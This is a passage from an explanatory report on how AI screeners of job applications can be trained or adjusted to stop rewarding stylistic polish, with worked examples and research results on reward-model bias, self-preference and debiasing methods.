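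A structured form has different drawbacks. Someone has to write good questions for each job, and an applicant for forty jobs has to answer forty sets of them. Applicants can also easily lie on yes-or-no questions, so the employer has to check the answers that matter, at least for people it interviews. Long open questions let polish influence the result again, since Paula can paste them into her tool. There is little direct evidence, and a sensible trial would give a random half of applicants the structured form and compare how people with and without AI tools fare on each version.

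An employer that does want prose can build writing help into the application form. The best test of this is the 2021 experiment by van Inwegen and colleagues, in which such help increased hiring. The applications were read by people, so the result shows that the help is practical but doesn't show that it removes an AI screener's preference.

Help with writing also has to be used to make a difference. When Freelancer.com built an AI letter writer into its site, 64.6% of eligible workers tried it at least once, according to Cui and colleagues, and it wrote 16.8% of all cover letters. Access to the tool improved how well letters were tailored by a modest 0.16 standard deviations. The eligible workers were paying members who regularly applied for work online. Take-up might be lower among people like the chatbot non-users in Pew's survey, most of whom said they weren't interested. It might be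 higher if the tool were free and appeared beside the text box.

The tool's design matters as well as its price. A tool that writes the whole letter would make applications more alike and less informative. Nell would get most of what Paula pays for from a tool that corrects her sentences and prompts her to check for anything the advert requires that she has left out, and she would still supply the facts herself.

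## Training screening models to ignore polish

Prompts and rewrites don't change the screening model itself. Someone with access to the model could instead train it to give Nell's plain CV and a polished version of it the same score. Experiments on language models that judge chat answers and research ideas have reduced the influence of style, in some cases by half or more, usually lowering accuracy by a few points at most. None of these experiments trained a model on job applications or trained a screener already in use. Some of the methods may also teach a model to mark polished text down.

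### Same facts, same score

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a model counterfactually invariant if changing the irrelevant parts of a text does not change its prediction. The main aim of training is to make screeners invariant to polish. But a screener that gives every application 5 out of 10 is invariant, so employers also need scores to differ when the facts in the applications differ.

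Training needs an objective, a formula for how wrong the model is, which the training process tries to make as small as possible. This one is adapted from Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*:

Loss = (plain score − merit)² + α × (plain score − polished score)²

Merit is the score an application should get based on its facts, such as the average rating from experts who saw only a list of those facts. The first term rewards accuracy. The second penalises any difference within the pair, and α sets how much that difference counts. Wu and colleagues mostly used an α of 10.

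Suppose that Nell's application merits a 7. The table shows the loss for three possible screeners.

| Screener | Plain score | Polished score | Accuracy term | Penalty, α = 10 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.5 | 7.5 | 0.25 | 10 | 10.25 |
| After successful training | 6.9 | 7.0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Gives everyone a 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The trained screener has the lowest loss on this pair, but the useless one in the last row beats the untrained one. If α were 1, the untrained screener's loss would be only 1.25, while the useless one's would still be 4. A penalty that is too strong can therefore push a model towards giving everyone similar scores.

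Training examples in which the facts differ help counter this. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) combines ranked pairs, where one text has better substance, with pairs labelled as ties. In hiring, a ranked pair could be Nell's CV with and without her experience of stock-control software, and a tied pair could be her CV before and after polishing.

The merit ratings are probably harder to get than the pairs. Past shortlists are the obvious source, but the recruiters who made them may have rewarded polish too, and even a small amount of this bias can strongly affect a model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a model trained on clean data plus pairs that falsely labelled bold text as better than the same text without bold. These made up only 0.7% of the training pairs, yet the model chose bold text 89% of the time.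 A training method designed to remove the bias brought that figure close to 50%. Filtering out the biased pairs helped less and made the model substantially less accurate.

### Training on rewritten pairs

A vendor could carry out the training in four steps:

1. Prepare plain and polished versions with the same facts, as for a paired test, but use several tools for the polishing.
2. Make weaker versions by removing a qualification.
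3. Train the model to score the polished pairs equally and the weakened versions lower.
4. Test it on new applications, polished with a tool that the training did not use.

Wu and colleagues did something similar with a reward model, which is trained to predict human ratings. They had Llama 3 70B paraphrase each rated chat answer and penalized the reward model for scoring the answer and its paraphrase differently. Then they tested whether the model still picked the better of two answers after 28 kinds of change to the text, including paraphrases, typos and odd formatting.

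| Type of question | Accuracy on original text, standard → with penalty | Points lost when the text changes, standard → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 20.7 → 15.8 |

The penalty roughly halved the loss in both kinds of chat but lowered scores on the original text by three or four points. When the researchers used the paraphrases as ordinary training examples, without the penalty, the loss in ordinary chat fell only to 12.2 points.

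The result for difficult chat is less encouraging than it looks, because the loss from paraphrasing alone fell only from 6.6 to 6.4 points. The two answers in difficult chat differ only subtly, and screeners face a similar problem when candidates are closely matched, since a little polish is then most likely to change their order.

Training of this kind doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that judge a robot's progress on a task. When training penalised variance in their scores across paraphrases of the same instruction, the models became more consistent and more accurate.

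Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, trained judges on pairs of answers to prefer a plainer correct answer over a wrong one that GPT-4o had written with superficial attractions, such as a confident tone, impressive citations or neat formatting. With ordinary training, a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B reversed 33.3% of its correct judgments when the researchers added such irrelevant cues. With the new training, it reversed 12.2%, but its accuracy on the original answers fell from 77.0% to 75.5%.

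Large general-purpose models did about as well without special training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 10.2% of its correct judgments, while the comparable Qwen judge reversed 10.8% after training. Claude was also more accurate on the originals, at 83.9% versus 72.1%. An employer with a small, style-sensitive screener might gain more by replacing it than by retraining it. However, formatting alone still reversed 22.1% of Claude's correct judgments.

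### Correcting for measured style

A developer can also change how much each existing training example counts. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) measured how individual preference pairs affected a reward model and reweighted them to reduce its style bias. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the test pairs where style pointed towards the wrong answer.

Overall accuracy stayed about the same, so losses on other pairs must have largely offset this gain. Presumably style had pointed to the right answer in those pairs. If good applicants for a job also tend to write well, a screener that ignores style could lose some accuracy in the same way. The reweighting also made the model worse on part of a safety test, and Wang and colleagues traced this to a small class of training pairs.

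Statistical control is more direct. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), one model learns how scores depend on length. The reward model then learns to predict human preferences while keeping its scores as uncorrelated as possible with those predicted from length alone. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects for the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and uses of bold text, and does so while the model is in use, without retraining it.

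In hiring, a screener whose scores are unrelated to length would undervalue experience, because someone with ten years of relevant experience usually has a longer CV than someone with two. It would be safer to estimate the effect of length from pairs of applications that state the same facts, so that differences in experience don't affect the estimate. If polishing adds 50 words and 0.2 points on average in these pairs, that is a reasonable basis for a correction. Veitch and colleagues make the general point that the right method depends on what causes what in the data.

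### Training a separate style detector

A vendor that cannot retrain the screening model can train a small model to advise it. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 600 research ideas, so their study is the closest of these experiments to grant screening. They prepared 15 versions of each idea. Some changed only the style, for instance by adding grand claims, while others removed substance or introduced a flaw.

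The detector identifies the style of a text and how far it departs from neutral writing. It then passes both to the judge, with an instruction not to reward the style. The judge stays unchanged.

On average across four general-purpose judges, the effect of style on scores fell only slightly, from 0.566 to 0.501 points, while the share of pairs in which the judge scored the stronger idea higher rose from 50% to 76%. This table, calculated from the published results, shows large differences between the judges.

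| Judge | Effect of style in points, without → with detector | Stronger idea scored higher, without → with detector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 14% → 57% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 80% → 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 62% → 69% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 46% → 88% |

The two larger judges became more sensitive to style, perhaps partly because their scores began to cover more of the scale, which would increase every difference between scores. Even so, a vendor that relied on the average could install the detector and make its own screener more sensitive to style.

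Training the detector mattered. When Ji and colleagues used an untrained language model to supply the information about style, the average effect of style rose to 0.999 points, which they interpret as overcorrection. They also found that, in one setting, a model built for reviewing papers hardly responded to style but also never scored the stronger idea higher.

### Changing the model's activations

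As a model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. If some pattern in these numbers represents style, a developer can remove it without retraining the model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this for several biases in five reward models. To remove a preference about length, they recorded the activations for short and long versions of the same correct answers, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a direction *p* (scaled to length 1), which they removed from the activations *h* for every new text:

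New *h* = *h* − (*p* · *h*) × *p*

In two dimensions, if *h* is (3, 4) and *p* is (1, 0), the new *h* is (0, 4). The screener loses everything the first number represented, including any information about an applicant's experience.

The method reduced the length bias, and average accuracy on a general test fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. But Fein and colleagues also found that the reward models favoured or penalised the writing styles of particular language models. This bias is the one most like self-preference, and they consider it too entangled with content for such a simple correction. The correlations with writing style averaged only about 0.1, although each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some styles.

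*SteerRM* (2026) uses a second network to split the activations into smaller features and suppresses only those linked to style. Across six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on pairs where style conflicted with correctness, and overall performance stayed about the same.

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways to reduce self-preference itself. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's, and three other models decided which summary was better. The researchers then either added a fixed "steering" pattern to the judge's activations or fine-tuned the judge on examples of good and bad choices. The table shows how many of the judge's original choices each method reversed. The steering patterns come from comparisons that did not tell the judge which model wrote each summary.

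| Method | Wrongly chose its own summary | Rightly chose its own summary | Rightly chose the other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, from averaged activations | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering, from optimisation | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

A good method would reverse all the choices in the first column and none in the others. Steering with averaged activations mostly made the judge pick the other summary, whether or not that summary was better. Fine-tuning corrected only half of the unjustified choices but reversed far fewer of the choices in the other columns, so it looks like the better starting point for a screener.

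### When clear wording reveals something real

The most basic objection to all these methods is that nobody can separate polish from content cleanly. In human checks by Ji and colleagues, 92.5% of a sample of rewrites meant to change only the style had kept the substance, as had 87.5% of the most heavily hyped versions. If a rewrite changes the substance and a developer still labels it a tie with the original, the model learns to ignore real differences.

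Checking the pairs deals with much of this. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether each generated answer was still worse than the correct one, and discarded 11.9% of the generated answers. Without the check, the trained judge did worse on most tests. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018), which used an early version of the pair penalty, suggests leaving out pairs whose two versions should not be treated equally. A pair in which "scheduled" has become "led" should not be treated as a tie. It could be a useful example of a change that matters, though the screener still cannot verify whether the applicant led anything.

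A related worry is that the screener may detect Nell's scheduling experience only in the polished version. Training could equalise the scores by making the screener ignore that experience or by teaching it to recognise the plain wording. The accuracy term favours the second, because the experience is part of Nell's merit. The training would then make the screener better at reading applications as well as fairer.

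No training method can settle whether good writing should count in its own right. The employer has to decide that before the training starts.

### When the screener starts to punish polish

Some reward models already overcorrect for length. Fein and colleagues tested several recent models that developers had trained on data meant to remove a preference for long answers. They gave the models correct answers to maths problems in a concise version of about 170 words and a wordy one of about 480. Some models preferred a shorter wrong answer to the wordy correct answer more often than to the concise one.

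The judges that Zhou and colleagues trained may also have learned to penalize style. After training, the Qwen reward model was more accurate when the wrong answer had superficial attractions (80.5%) than on the original pairs (75.5%). The added style should not have helped a model that ignored it. But in training, the answers with added style were always wrong, so the model could learn to treat style as a sign of a wrong answer. Most of the test had the same pattern, so this habit would have raised the model's score. A screener with this habit would mark Paula down for using her writing tool.

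The pair penalty is safer because it squares the difference, so scoring the polished version one point too low incurs the same penalty as scoring it one point too high. The training data should also include strong applications with polish and weak ones without it, so that polish does not predict merit. In testing, the developer should check both the size and direction of the remaining difference.

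Developers should measure a screening model's preference for polish before correcting it, because models differ. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three of five models preferred longer answers, while Claude preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. A standard correction against length would have made Claude's bias worse. In a test of relevance judgments for search results, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found no general preference for AI-written text.

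Current models do not seem to give people lower ratings for disclosing AI help with writing. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and changed only the statement about AI use. None of the six AI reviewers gave significantly different ratings when the statement mentioned help with writing, but all six gave lower ratings on average when it said that AI had done all the work.

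This test covered what authors disclosed rather than how polished their prose was, and its reviews cost about six cents each. A vendor could still use the same design to check whether training had made its screener biased against AI. The check would matter most for people writing in a second language, whose work AI detectors often wrongly flag as AI-written.

### When applicants switch to a new tool

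A screener trained on one tool's rewrites might learn to ignore only that tool's style. Wu and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, since their model trained only on paraphrases but also became less sensitive to typos and other changes it had never seen. However, one model wrote both the training and test paraphrases, so the experiment does not show what happens when applicants switch to a different AI tool.

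A practical solution is to train the screener on applications polished with several tools and keep another tool back for the test. If the net advantage of polish is near zero for the three training tools but six points for the fourth, the screener has learned to ignore polish from those three tools but not polish in general. *FairJudge* (2026) trains a judge on answers that keep their meaning but vary in length, format and source model, among other things. Such training may carry over to other tools, because the screeners in Pagan and colleagues' study rewarded much the same features whichever tool had written the letter. A vendor would still need to repeat the test whenever a widely used tool changes.

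### Who should do the training

The model's developer has the most power over the problem because it controls the training data and the activations, and a change it makes reaches every screener built on the model. But it does not know which jobs those screeners will be used for, and most of its customers want a model that can tell good writing from bad. It would be unreasonable to expect a general-purpose model to ignore style everywhere. The developer could publish paired-test results for screening and let vendors fine-tune the model for that task.

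The screening vendor is usually in the best position to do the training, because it knows that the model will read applications, sees applications from many employers, and can spread the cost. The cost need not be high. Ji and colleagues trained their detector, a small add-on to a 4-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 pairs. Vendors that build on a model such as ChatGPT or Claude cannot access its activations, but they can still use a detector that works through the prompt, or switch to an open model.

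Few employers or universities could train a model, and most have too few applications to do it well. But only the institution knows what the job or course requires, so it should decide what the screener may reward and test the finished screener on its own applications before using it. It should also try simpler remedies before training. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% just by having models compare answers one quality at a time (*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*). An institution that builds its own screener also has to do the vendor's share of the work.

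### A warehouse job and a writing job

For a warehouse job, two applications with the same facts should get the same score, and any remaining effect of polish is an error. Test designers call such an influence construct-irrelevant, meaning that it affects the score but isn't part of what the test should measure. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) examines this problem in automated scoring of written answers on tests that are not about writing.

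For a press officer, some of the difference is relevant. Separate scores would let an employer use one screener for both jobs. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a résumé-screening system, already gives separate marks out of ten for content, structure and language. Leaving structure aside, an employer could combine the other two with a weight *w* that depends on the job:

Total = (1 − *w*) × content + *w* × language

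Suppose Nell and Paula both get 7 for content, but Nell gets 5 for language and Paula gets 9. For the warehouse job, *w* is 0, so they tie at 7. For the press job, *w* is 0.3, so Nell gets 6.4 and Paula gets 7.6.

This works only if polish does not affect the content mark. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, style changed the judges' clarity marks most, but it also changed their feasibility marks by 0.7 points. The content mark therefore needs the same-facts training for both jobs, and only the language mark should depend on the prose.

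The employer also has to choose what the language mark should reward. One option is to match human taste. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. Training on pairs that differed in jargon, length or vagueness cut the models' rate to about 23% and lowered their performance on a general test by roughly 0.9%. Matching human taste is sensible for a press office, where people will read what the new employee writes, but wrong for the warehouse, because a screener that penalized jargon as people do would still be judging applicants on their prose.

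Even for the press officer, the language mark should come from a supervised exercise, not from a CV that Paula's tool may have polished.
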